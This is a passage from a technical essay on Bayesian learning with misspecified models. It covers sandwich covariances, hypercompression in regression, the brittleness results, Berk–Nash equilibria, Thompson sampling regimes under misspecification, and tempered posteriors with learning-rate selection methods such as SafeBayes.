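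The system would converge on the 45% hypothesis for any true rate below about 71%, so at even odds it would bet on the wrong side if the true rate is between 50% and 71%. A true rate of 70% is closer to 90% than to 45%, but the 90% hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 10%, and KL divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis that assigns low probability to common events. Jewson notes that the penalty grows without limit as the assigned probability approaches zero, so a few outlying observations, or a slight change to the tails of the model's distribution, can lead to very different conclusions.

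Some models get one quantity right and another badly wrong. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a system that fits a bell curve to data from some other distribution. If that distribution has a finite variance, the system learns the correct mean and standard deviation with enough data, so a decision that depends only on the mean will be fine. But the system may greatly underestimate the chance of an extreme event. The true probability of an observation at least six standard deviations from the mean could be as much as 14 million times the bell curve's figure. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that a moderate amount of data would make this extreme case obvious. They are more worried about distributions that look like a bell curve in the middle and have somewhat fatter tails, because a reasonable sample may not reveal the difference.

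### Intervals of the wrong width

For a correct model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that a 95% interval covers the truth about 95% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the theorem to wrong models. The posterior still approaches a bell curve, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and narrows around the closest hypothesis. For a single parameter, its variance is

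$$\frac{1}{nV},$$

where $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. But if someone repeated the whole exercise with new data, the estimate would vary with a variance of

$$\frac{J}{nV^2},$$

where $J$ is the variance, under the true distribution, of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. In a correct model, $J$ and $V$ both equal the Fisher information, and the two formulas agree. In a wrong model they generally differ. With several parameters, the second formula becomes $V^{-1}JV^{-1}/n$, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$.

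Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes each observation has a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the system's 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time, so the interval is far too wide. More data changes neither percentage, because the interval's width and the estimate's actual error shrink at the same rate.

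The econometrician Ulrich Müller showed in 2013 that when the model is wrong and the aim is to estimate the closest hypothesis, a decision-maker with a large sample generally lowers their average loss by replacing the posterior with a bell curve that has the same centre but the sandwich covariance.

Suppose a system uses 100 temperature readings to set a safety limit. The readings have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, but the model assumes 1. The loss is 1 for each degree the limit is too high and 19 for each degree it is too low, so the best limit is one that the true temperature has a 5% chance of exceeding. The ordinary posterior puts the limit 0.16 degrees above the average reading, and the sandwich covariance puts it 0.49 degrees above. Their average losses are 1.26 and 0.62, although the expected loss under the ordinary posterior is only 0.21. If errors in both directions led to equal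 losses, both methods would set the limit at the average reading, and the width of the posterior would not matter.

The sandwich covariance helps less when the observations share an error that the model leaves out. Suppose 100 sensors measure the same quantity. Each has its own independent error with a variance of 1, and a nearby motor adds a shared error, also with a variance of 1. The model has the correct total variance of 2 for each reading but treats the errors as independent, so it gives the average reading a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 0.14. Averaging reduces the independent errors but not the shared one, so the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 1/100}$, or about 1.

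With 100 sensors, the system's nominal 95% interval then covers the truth about 22% of the time. Coverage would be 95% with a single reading and about 2% with 10,000, so more data make the system more overconfident here. Calculating the sandwich covariance in the usual way, from the scatter of the readings, would lower the coverage for 100 sensors to about 15%. The shared error moves all the readings together, so it does not show up in their scatter. Museum visitors caused the same kind of problem when they blocked many of the robot Rhino's sensors at once.

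### Half the points at the origin

Berk's theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, but a system may have to act long before then. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this problem with linear regression, one of the most widely used statistical models. They chose a case that should favour Bayes' rule, because the closest hypothesis in the model also predicts best by squared error and correctly specifies the size of its own errors.

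The task was to predict a number $y$ from a number $x$ by averaging over polynomials of up to degree 50. The model assumes that points scatter around the curve by the same amount everywhere. Each point was generated by tossing a fair coin. On heads, $x$ was a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ was zero plus some noise. On tails, both were exactly zero.

The correct curve is the flat line $y = 0$, which is the simplest curve in the model and has a substantial prior probability. The model is wrong only about the noise. But after 100 points, the average curve under the posterior was far from flat and predicted badly. Ordinary Bayes did very well on the half of the data that remained after removing the points at the origin, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line.

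In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used 50 separate predictors, of which only four affected $y$. As data accumulated, the posterior moved to models with more and more irrelevant predictors. For roughly the first hundred points, the squared prediction error was about three times that of the best hypothesis in the model, and the system was also overconfident. It eventually recovered, but recovery took far more data with 100 predictors than with 50. When the noise matched the model, the extra predictors made almost no difference.

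This suggests that with an unlimited number of predictors the system might never recover, though the experiment cannot prove it. Peter Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that a system can fail to recover in a more artificial classification problem. There, most of the posterior probability stays on bad hypotheses forever, although the hypotheses that receive it keep changing.

This happens because the posterior averages the predictions of many hypotheses. A complicated curve can follow the noisy points closely, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Such curves roughly agree at the origin, so their average gives points there a very high probability density. Elsewhere they are wrong in different directions, so averaging spreads out the forecast and limits the penalty for error. The average therefore predicts the data with a higher log-likelihood than the closest hypothesis,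 even though the individual curves are worse than the flat line.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 points, the average was so far ahead that, under the system's own model and prior, the probability of such a lead was less than one in ten trillion.

They repaired the fit with a learning rate below 1. In the polynomial example, their algorithm used the data to choose a rate of about 0.4, and the resulting curve predicted very well. In the main experiments, the algorithm needed about twice as many points as it did with a correct model, which is roughly what one would expect, since half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, the lower rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

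The researchers describe their data as "evilly chosen", and say further study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur in real data. The problem was smaller but remained when they moved the easy points slightly off the origin. Changing the prior usually didn't help. One commonly recommended prior worked well in the main set-up, but failed when they increased the share of easy points. Several standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems, so the experiment gives little reason to abandon Bayesian inference for them. It does give a strong reason not to assume that a few hundred observations will be enough to find the closest hypothesis.

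### The brittleness debate

Owhadi and colleagues ask how much a system's conclusions can change if somebody alters the model very slightly. When there are only a few possible outcomes, the conclusions change little. In one of their examples, a bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the odd one is 91%. Small errors about the number of coins or their fairness barely change this figure.

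"On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference" proves that, for continuous quantities measured precisely enough, an arbitrarily small change to a model and prior can lead to almost any conclusion, however much data the system has. The size of the change is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event.

In their example, a system estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 after a single observation of 0.5. Its hypotheses range from distributions concentrated near 0 to distributions concentrated near 1, and its estimate is 0.5. In a second, almost identical model, nearly all of the hypotheses have a tiny gap around 0.5, where the probability density is a billion times lower. Only the few hypotheses with means very close to 1 lack this gap. The observation of 0.5 therefore practically rules out every hypothesis with a gap, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

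One objection is that the gap is at 0.5 only because whoever placed it already knew the observation. The observation would almost certainly have missed a tiny gap placed in advance. Owhadi and colleagues reply that statisticians who test a conclusion against a range of priors always look for the worst prior given the data, so this objection would count against all such tests. But they concede that the worst case is not the only measure of robustness.

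One could also object that the altered model makes the actual data absurdly improbable. Owhadi and colleagues answer with an example in which the system estimates the chance that a quantity exceeds a threshold. Before any data, no prior under consideration puts this chance above 50%. They then require every distribution to give each data point a probability within a set factor of the one given by a reference distribution. With a factor of 1.1, the highest possible estimate is about 55% after one data point and 99% after 25. With a factor of 1, the conclusions are stable, but the system can't learn anything, because the data are equally probable under every hypothesis. They conclude that a system loses stability as it gains the ability to learn.

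Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, accept that the brittleness does not seem to be mainly due to the Bayesian method and holds more generally. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarser, simpler models may be safer when information is limited.

The objection about the gap seems right to me for ordinary use, because a designer who fixes the model before seeing the data is unlikely to hit the worst case by chance.

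But another of their examples requires no knowledge of the data. A prior that excludes the truth never leads to it, but moving a tiny share of its probability to the truth gives an almost identical prior that does, under suitable conditions.

If the coin system gives the true rate of 60% a prior probability of one in a million and splits the rest equally between 45% and 90%, the true rate typically becomes as probable as the 45% hypothesis after about 290 tosses, and the system soon bets on heads for good. A system that gives the true rate a prior probability of zero keeps betting on tails. Lindley's advice against prior probabilities of zero relies on data being able to raise even a very small prior probability in this way.

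### What the data still correct

Data remove the influence of the prior in many wrong models. Two systems that share a model but start with very different priors will converge on the closest hypothesis if there is only one, the regularity conditions hold, and neither system has ruled it out. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right. For example, a hundred copies of the coin system with different priors would all end up betting on tails.

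A guarantee about forecasts also holds when the model is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a result by the statistician Andrew Barron that bounds how much worse a Bayesian's forecasts can be than those of the closest hypothesis. Forecasts are scored here by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The coin system gives any sequence of tosses the average of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give it, which is at least half the larger one. Its total log loss can therefore exceed that of the better hypothesis by at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however many tosses there are.

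This holds for every possible sequence, including those from a coin that the model excludes. But the comparison is only with the system's own hypotheses, and a small difference in log loss doesn't prevent large losses of money. Betting at even odds over a million tosses, the coin system would lose about 200,000, even though its log loss would stay within 0.69 of its better hypothesis's.

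## Wrong models when the system's actions determine its data

In the examples so far, the system's actions did not affect its data. The coin landed heads 60% of the time whether the system bet on heads or tails. But many automated systems influence what they observe. A program that sets high prices, for example, learns only how customers respond to high prices. If its model is also wrong, the data from its bad choices can lead it to repeat them.

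### How a choice selects the evidence

In the invented alarm system from earlier, the alarm sounds in 20% of normal runs, but the model fixes that rate at 5%. This time the system learns the fault rate, which is really 2%, from its records. A faulty run still costs 100, but the cost of stopping is now 40. The system can record whether the machine was faulty only if it runs the machine.

Suppose first that an operator always runs the machine and the system only keeps the records. The system's estimate of the fault rate approaches 2%, so it calculates a 27% chance of a fault after an alarm. The true chance is 8.4%, but both figures are below the break-even point of 40%, so if the system then took over, it would correctly keep the machine running after an alarm.

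Suppose the system makes decisions from the start, and its first estimate of the fault rate is 10%. After an alarm it calculates a 67% chance of a fault, so it stops. Alarms sound in 21.4% of runs, and because the system stops each time, it never observes that most of those machines were sound. The model fixes the rate of false alarms at 5%, so the system attributes the frequent alarms to a higher fault rate. Its estimate settles at about 17%, which puts the chance of a fault after an alarm at 79%, so it keeps stopping. This costs an average of 8.76 per run, compared with 2 for always running.

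A system that started with an estimate of 2% would have kept running and stayed near 2%. More data will not bring these two systems into agreement, because each collects different data.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of the states in which such a system can come to rest. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the share of rounds in which the system takes action $x$. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of consequence $y$ after that action, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ its probability under hypothesis $\theta$. The misfit of the hypothesis is

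$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the KL divergence for each action, weighted by how often the system takes it. The shares $\sigma$ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $\mu$ over the hypotheses that meets two conditions:

- Every action that the system takes has the highest expected utility under $\mu$.
- $\mu$ gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest misfit $K(\sigma,\theta)$.

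The second condition comes from Berk's theorem on convergence to the closest hypothesis, but the closest hypothesis now depends on the system's behaviour. An action that the system never takes has zero weight, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about that action without fitting any worse.

If each rule for responding to alarms counts as an action, the alarm example has two equilibria in which the system keeps to a single rule. In one, it always runs the machine and estimates the fault rate at 2%. In the other, it stops the machine after every alarm and estimates the rate at 17%. In a third, mixed equilibrium, it runs the machine after about 77% of alarms and estimates the rate at about 3.6%. From that estimate, it calculates that the chance of a fault after an alarm is exactly the break-even 40%, so it is indifferent between running and stopping. Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one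 equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many actions and consequences and the model meets some technical conditions. They also show that if a Bayesian system's behaviour settles down, it does so at an equilibrium.

The fit in equilibrium can still be poor. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that the definition requires only the smallest misfit possible within the model, which may be well above zero. The best-fitting hypothesis then gives wrong predictions even for actions that the system takes all the time. The alarm system that stops after every alarm predicts a fault with no alarm in 1.7% of runs, but such faults occur in only 0.2%. Its records therefore contain evidence that the model is wrong, but Bayes' rule does not use that evidence.

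### Systems that never settle

Some wrong models have no equilibrium in which the system always takes the same action. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenue of 68 and 20. Its model assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, which causes no error when there are only two prices. But the true line has sales of 42 at a price of zero, falling by 4 per unit of price. The model allows only lines with sales of 33 to 40 at a price of zero, falling by 3 to 3.5 per unit.

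If the monopolist always charges the same price, its data eventually make the other price look better. If it always charges 2, the line that fits its data starts at 40 and falls by 3 for each unit of price. This line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, which is more than the monopolist earns at the low price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts much higher revenue at the low price.

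In the only equilibrium, the monopolist mixes between the two prices, charging the low one in 35 rounds out of 36. The best-fitting line then predicts revenue of about 67 at either price, so the monopolist is indifferent between them. Occasionally charging the high price costs it an average of 1.33 per round.

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) had already shown that, in a special case of this problem, the monopolist can cycle between prices forever. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) found more order in such cycles by tracking how often an agent takes each action instead of which action it takes next.

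In one example from Esponda and colleagues, the outcome in each round is either high or low. The agent wins a payoff of 1 if it takes action 1 and the outcome is low, or if it takes action 2 and the outcome is high. Action 1 makes a high outcome 75% likely and action 2 makes it 25% likely, but the agent's model assumes that the action has no effect. Each action therefore produces evidence in favor of the other. The agent never stops switching, but the share of rounds in which it takes each action approaches one half. It expects to win half of its rounds but wins only a quarter, although always taking the same action would do no better. They also found an example with three actions in which the shares never settle.

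### The overconfident learner

The equilibrium can also be far from the truth even when the original error is small. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person who overestimates their own ability and never revises that estimate. In one example, an overconfident manager's team does worse than she expected, so she concludes that her colleagues are weak and takes over more of their work. Results get worse, and she becomes even more pessimistic about her colleagues.

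In the simplest version of the model, output is the agent's ability plus an unknown condition, such as the colleagues' skill, minus a loss if the agent's action does not match that condition. As an invented example, suppose that ability and the condition are both 0 and that each unit of mismatch lowers output by 0.8. The agent is certain that its ability is 1. It starts with the action 0, which is correct, expects an output of 1 and gets 0.

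If the action had to stay at 0, the agent's estimate of the condition would settle at about −0.56, which explains the disappointing output and does no harm. But if the agent can adjust, it lowers its action to match the estimate, which reduces output and lowers the estimate further. The action and estimate eventually settle at −5. The agent then expects an output of 1 − 5 = −4 and gets exactly that, because its mismatch of 5 reduces output by 4. Its error of 1 about its own ability causes this loss in every round.

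A larger penalty for the wrong action makes this worse. With a penalty of 0.9 per unit of mismatch, the estimate would settle at −10 and the loss would be 9. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, raising the penalty always moves the final estimate further from the truth. Underconfidence is much less harmful. If an agent believed its ability to be −1, its estimate would settle at 0.56 in the first version and it would lose only 0.44, because the loss from a wrong adjustment counteracts its growing optimism.

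Unlike the alarm system, the overconfident agent ends up predicting its average results correctly. Heidhues and colleagues show that its beliefs would even pass a test comparing the random errors it infers with their true distribution. They also show that overconfidence does no lasting harm if output depends on ability and the condition only through their combination, such as the total skill of a team. In that case, underestimating the condition makes up for overestimating ability, and the agent learns to act correctly.

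The theory is about people, but it requires only a fixed, overly optimistic estimate. It would also apply to a robot whose designers overstated the power of its motors and gave it no way to revise the figure. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tested the theory on human subjects and confirmed it. Letting biased people experiment and gather new information did not help them, and in some cases it made matters worse.

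### Thompson sampling with two hypotheses

A system that always takes the action with the highest expected reward may stop trying the others too soon. Thompson sampling is a common way to avoid this. In each round, the system draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It therefore tries an action less often as the action's chance of being best falls.

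Researchers usually study Thompson sampling on bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The method works well if the model is right. Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that if the actions' reward distributions are drawn from the system's priors, the system makes at most twice as many wrong choices, on average, as it would under any other policy.

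Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what can happen when the model is wrong, for two actions and two hypotheses. Let $A$ be a hypothesis under which action 1 is better, and $B$ one under which action 2 is better. For each action $i$, define

$$\Delta_i = D(P_i \,\|\, B_i) - D(P_i \,\|\, A_i),$$

where $P_i$ is the true distribution of rewards from that action and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the distributions under the two hypotheses. $\Delta_i$ is the average change in the log odds of $A$ against $B$ each time the system takes action $i$. If it is positive, rewards from that action tend to support $A$. For bell curves with a variance of 1, each divergence is half the squared error in the mean.

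The signs of $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ determine the long-run behaviour. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two actions' true average rewards.

| Regime | Signs | Long-run beliefs | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | $\Delta_1 > 0 > \Delta_2$ | Converge on $A$ or $B$, depending on luck | Zero or the whole gap |
| Uniform dominance | Both positive or both negative | Converge on the same hypothesis every time | Zero or the whole gap |
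| Self-defeating | $\Delta_1 < 0 < \Delta_2$ | Never settle | The gap times the share of rounds with the worse action |

In an invented self-confirming case, the true average rewards are 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. Hypothesis $A$ predicts 1 and 0, and hypothesis $B$ predicts 0 and 2. Each hypothesis is exactly right about the action for which it predicts the higher reward, and wrong about the other. $\Delta_1$ is 0.5 and $\Delta_2$ is −2.

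If the early rewards happen to favour $A$, the system mostly takes action 1. Each reward then multiplies the odds of $A$ by a typical factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The chance of trying action 2 falls so quickly that the system may never try it again, in which case it loses 1 per round. If the early rewards favour $B$, the system settles on action 2 and loses nothing further. The prior affects the probability of each outcome, but both are possible unless the prior rules out one of the hypotheses.

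Under uniform dominance, the result no longer depends on the early rewards, but it can still be bad. Dai and colleagues list zero regret for this regime, which assumes that the hypothesis the posterior converges on also identifies the better action. It may not. Suppose the true averages are still 1 and 2, but $A$ gives them as 1 and 0.5, and $B$ as 0 and 4. $A$ is now closer to the truth for both actions, so the posterior is certain to converge on it. Since $A$ makes action 1 look better, the system ends up choosing action 1 and losing 1 per round.

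In the self-defeating regime, each hypothesis leads to an action whose rewards count against it. Suppose that actions 1 and 2 have true average rewards of 1.2 and 1.0, while $A$ predicts 2 and 1, and $B$ predicts 1 and 2. Each hypothesis predicts an average of 2 from the action it favors, which is more than either action yields. Under $A$, the system takes action 1 and gets 1.2 on average, which is closer to the 1 that $B$ predicts. Under $B$, it takes action 2 and gets 1.0 on average, exactly as $A$ predicts. Here $\Delta_1$ is −0.3 and $\Delta_2$ is 0.5.

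The log odds then keep moving up and down without any long-run trend, so the share $p$ of rounds with action 1 must satisfy

$$-0.3\,p + 0.5\,(1 - p) = 0.$$

This gives $p = 0.625$. The system takes the worse action 37.5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.075 per round. Choosing by coin toss would lose 0.10 per round, so even with unlimited data and correct updating, the system does only a little better than chance.

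Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a firm that doesn't know how high demand is and misjudges how strongly customers respond to price. If the firm underestimates that response, it sells less than expected at a high price. This looks like low demand, so the firm cuts the price. It then sells more than expected, which looks like high demand, and the firm may switch between the two prices forever. If the firm overestimates the response, it eventually stays with one price, possibly the wrong one.

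The analysis also extends to larger models. A system may discard some hypotheses and keep switching among the rest. The results suggest that switching among all the hypotheses forever becomes less likely as their number grows.

### Bounds on regret

If the model is correct, Thompson sampling's total regret typically grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round falls towards zero. In all three regimes above, the average regret can stay constant instead. Machine-learning researchers therefore tend to look for worst-case regret bounds that depend on how wrong the model is.

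The simplest bound applies when a system's estimate of every action's average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If the system chooses the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per round, because it can overestimate that action by at most $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the best action by at most $\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.05, it loses at most 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Bounds for systems that are still learning usually add a term for the reward lost while learning, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

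Reinforcement learning deals with longer tasks, in which each action also affects the situation the system faces next, so errors can build up. Suppose that a task lasts $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and that the model is wrong only in its probabilities for the next situation, which are off by at most $\varepsilon$ for any event. The model's forecast and the real course of events then diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Over the whole task, the model's estimate of the total reward from any policy is off by at most $\varepsilon H^2/2$, so the policy that looks best earns at most $\varepsilon H^2$ less than the best policy. For a task of 100 steps, an error of 0.001 limits the loss to 10 out of a possible 100. With an error of 0.01, the limit is 100, which is the whole possible reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

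Both bounds require the model to be accurate everywhere, including for actions that the system never takes, but learning doesn't ensure this. In the self-confirming example, the system can become certain of a hypothesis that is exactly right about action 1 and wrong by 2 about action 2. The same problem arises in longer tasks, for which *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes Berk–Nash equilibrium, with the misfit weighted by how often the system is in each situation and takes each action there. Errors about situations that the system avoids therefore don't count toward the misfit.

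Dai and colleagues cite Fan and Glynn, who found that bandit algorithms optimised for a particular model are fragile when that model is even slightly wrong.

### When exploration helps

The obvious remedy is to make the system try the actions it neglects. This can work if the model contains a hypothesis that leads to the right action and the missing data would support that hypothesis, but it may take a lot of exploration.

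Suppose that the system in the self-confirming example has settled on action 1, and an operator overrides it with action 2 in one round out of ten. On average over ten rounds, the nine rewards from action 1 raise the log odds of $A$ by a total of 4.5, and the one reward from action 2 lowers them by 2. The system therefore grows more certain that action 2 yields nothing, even though the rewards it has recorded from action 2 average 2. The operator would have to override the system in more than a fifth of the rounds to reverse the trend.

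The alarm system is even harder to correct. If an operator sometimes runs the machine after an alarm, the system starts to record how often the machine was sound. But it still treats every alarm that led to a stop as a likely fault. The operator would have to run the machine after about 77% of alarms before the estimated fault rate fell far enough for the system to run it on its own. An operator who counted the faults would find about eight in the first hundred such runs, and could conclude that stopping isn't worth 40.

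Counting works because it doesn't rely on a false assumption about how often the alarm sounds in normal runs. In the self-confirming example, a system could likewise estimate each action's average reward separately. After trying each action 25 times, it would have about a 0.02% chance of ranking the actions wrongly.

More exploration cannot help in the uniform dominance example, because rewards from both actions favour the hypothesis that leads to the worse action. In the self-defeating example, the system already tries both actions forever. Dai and colleagues point out that the signs of $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ depend on the truth and the model, not on the rule for choosing actions. Exploring differently can change how often the system takes each action, or how likely it is to settle on the wrong one, but not which hypothesis the rewards from each action favour.

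A system that decides for itself how much to explore must also use its wrong model to estimate the cost of exploring. Running the machine after an alarm actually costs 8.4 on average, far less than the 40 for stopping, but the alarm system calculates that running it costs 79. The system is also nearly certain of its estimated fault rate, so it expects to learn almost nothing from running the machine. It therefore keeps stopping the machine, because that maximizes expected utility under its model.

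## Changing the update rule

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so a system that uses it can become certain of one that fits the data badly. Some statisticians conclude that a system whose model is known to be wrong needs a different rule. They start from an alternative derivation of the ordinary posterior that doesn't assume any hypothesis is true.

### Bayes' rule as an optimisation

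In 2016 the statisticians Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker treated updating as a choice among all the ways of spreading probability over the hypotheses. Each candidate $q$ has two costs. The first is its average misfit to the data, and the second is its KL divergence from the prior:

$$F(q) = \sum_H q(H)\,[-\ln P(E \mid H)] + \sum_H q(H)\ln\frac{q(H)}{P(H)}.$$

Combining the logarithms gives

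$$F(q) = \sum_H q(H)\ln\frac{q(H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)} = D\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid E)\big) - \ln P(E).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the divergence is zero only if $q$ is the ordinary posterior. The ordinary posterior therefore minimizes the total.

In the invented alarm example, the system starts with a 2% probability of a fault, and then the alarm sounds. If the probability stayed at 2%, the misfit would be 2.94 and the distance from the prior would be 0, for a total of 2.94. If it moved to 50%, the misfit would fall to 1.55 but the distance would rise to 1.27, for a total of 2.82. The lowest possible total is 2.70, at the 27% that Bayes' rule gives.

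According to Jewson, this makes the posterior a valid response to the data even under a wrong model, for anyone who accepts the log-likelihood score and the KL divergence. With KL divergence, updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. The log-likelihood is the only score that both rewards true probabilities and depends solely on the probability given to what happened. But a designer may have other priorities, and in 2022 Jeremias Knoblauch and colleagues let the designer change both the score and the divergence.

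### Replacing the log-likelihood

Suppose the designer replaces the negative log-likelihood with some other loss $\ell(H,E)$. The same algebra then gives the Gibbs posterior,

$$q(H) \propto P(H)\,e^{-\ell(H,E)}.$$

Replacing the log-likelihood with another loss helps when the log-likelihood gives too much weight to data that the model can't explain. In an invented example, nine thermometers read 20 degrees and a faulty one reads 80. A system that assumes bell-curve errors and starts with a flat prior centres its posterior on the average, 26 degrees. If the loss is instead the sum of absolute errors, the best-fitting value is the median, 20 degrees, and it would still be 20 if the faulty thermometer read 800.

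A loss can also target the quantity that a decision depends on, without modelling everything else. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, give a medical example. Doctors want to know how much a measurement, such as blood pressure, must improve before patients feel better. One can fit a standard curve for the probability that a patient reports feeling better and use the improvement at which it crosses 50%. Alternatively, the loss can be the number of patients that a threshold misclassifies, which avoids fitting a curve.

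Wu and Martin simulated patients whose responses did not follow the standard curve. In the most severe case, with 400 patients, nominal 95% intervals from the curve contained the right threshold less than 30% of the time, even after adjustments to the learning rate. Coverage had been above 70% with 100 patients, so more data made it worse. A Gibbs posterior based on misclassification, with a well-chosen learning rate, reached 96% coverage, but its intervals were almost three times as long.

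### How SafeBayes picks a learning rate

A less drastic change is to keep the log-likelihood but multiply the misfit cost by a learning rate $\eta$. The result is the tempered posterior,

$$q(H) \propto P(H)\,P(E \mid H)^{\eta}.$$

A learning rate of $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged whatever the data. With $\eta = 1/2$, a hundred observations count as much as fifty would under Bayes' rule.

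Using a learning rate sometimes corrects the error completely. The earlier system assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 3. A learning rate of $1/9$, the ratio of the assumed variance to the true variance, restores its intervals to 95% coverage. But a designer who knew that ratio would correct the model instead, so the system has to estimate the rate from data.

Peter Grünwald proposed an algorithm for this in 2012, called SafeBayes. Grünwald and van Ommen describe its steps:

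1. List some candidate rates, starting at 1 and shrinking by a constant factor.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, calculate the tempered posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. Score every hypothesis by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next observation, and average these scores using the posterior's weights.
4. Add up the averages over all the data, and choose the rate with the lowest total. If there is a tie, choose the highest of the tied rates.

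The order of operations in the third step matters. An ordinary Bayesian would average the hypotheses' probabilities before taking the logarithm. When Grünwald and van Ommen tried this, the procedure tended to pick rates close to 1, which didn't improve the predictions.

Suppose a posterior is split equally between two hypotheses that give the next observation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which scores 0.69. Scoring the hypotheses separately and then averaging gives 1.20. The two methods would agree if both hypotheses had given 0.5. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only because its hypotheses compensate for one another's errors. Such a posterior was the problem in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions.

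They also tested a variant that scores the single hypothesis at the posterior's average parameter values. When the noise level is fixed, this variant amounts to choosing the rate with the smallest squared prediction errors, much like cross-validation. Neither version was clearly better in their experiments, but Wu and Martin got better results from the original.

### Other ways to choose the rate

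Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three alternatives. In one test, a linear regression model assumed constant noise, but the true noise depended heavily on one predictor. The table gives the results for the most severe version. Coverage is how often a nominal 95% region contained the true coefficients.

| Method | How it chooses the rate | Average rate, 100 and 400 points | Coverage, 100 and 400 points |
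|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Minimises the total score described above | 0.75 and 0.78 | 87% and 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | Makes the expected information gain equal to that of ordinary Bayes under a correct model | 0.94 and 0.89 | 80% and 81% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | Matches the posterior's spread to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data | 2.45 and 1.25 | 38% and 69% |
| Syring and Martin | Resamples the data and adjusts the rate until 95% of the regions contain the original estimate | 0.54 and 0.53 | 98% and 95% |

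The last method did best, as one would expect, since it is the only one designed to achieve the right coverage. Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that it always achieves it. The methods differed much less when the errors merely had fatter tails than the model assumed.

No method can find an error that does not show up in the data. In the earlier example of 100 sensors disturbed by the same motor, a learning rate of about $1/50$ would make the intervals the right width, but choosing the rate by resampling the readings would give about 2.

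A fixed learning rate also doesn't change which hypothesis is closest. The earlier coin system, which allows only 45% or 90% heads when the true figure is 60%, ends up certain of 45% at any positive learning rate. Halving the learning rate only delays the switch to betting on tails, typically from about eight tosses to about sixteen. In the two-action problems where the system's choices determine its data, a learning rate multiplies $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ by the same positive number. Their signs stay the same, so a self-confirming problem remains self-confirming.

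The statisticians Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson introduced coarsened posteriors, which avoid this certainty. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) explains that a coarsened posterior conditions on the model having produced data with a distribution similar to that of the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data as in ordinary Bayes. With many observations, this is roughly a tempered posterior, and in one common version the learning rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$ after $n$ observations, so the data never count for more than $\alpha$ observations. If $\alpha$ is 5, the coin system's odds in favour of 45% settle at about 3.8 to one, its forecast for heads stays near 54%, and it keeps betting on heads. If $\alpha$ is 8, it ends up betting on tails. The designer has to choose in advance how similar the distributions must be, and here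 the bet depends on that choice.

### Posteriors that stay spread out

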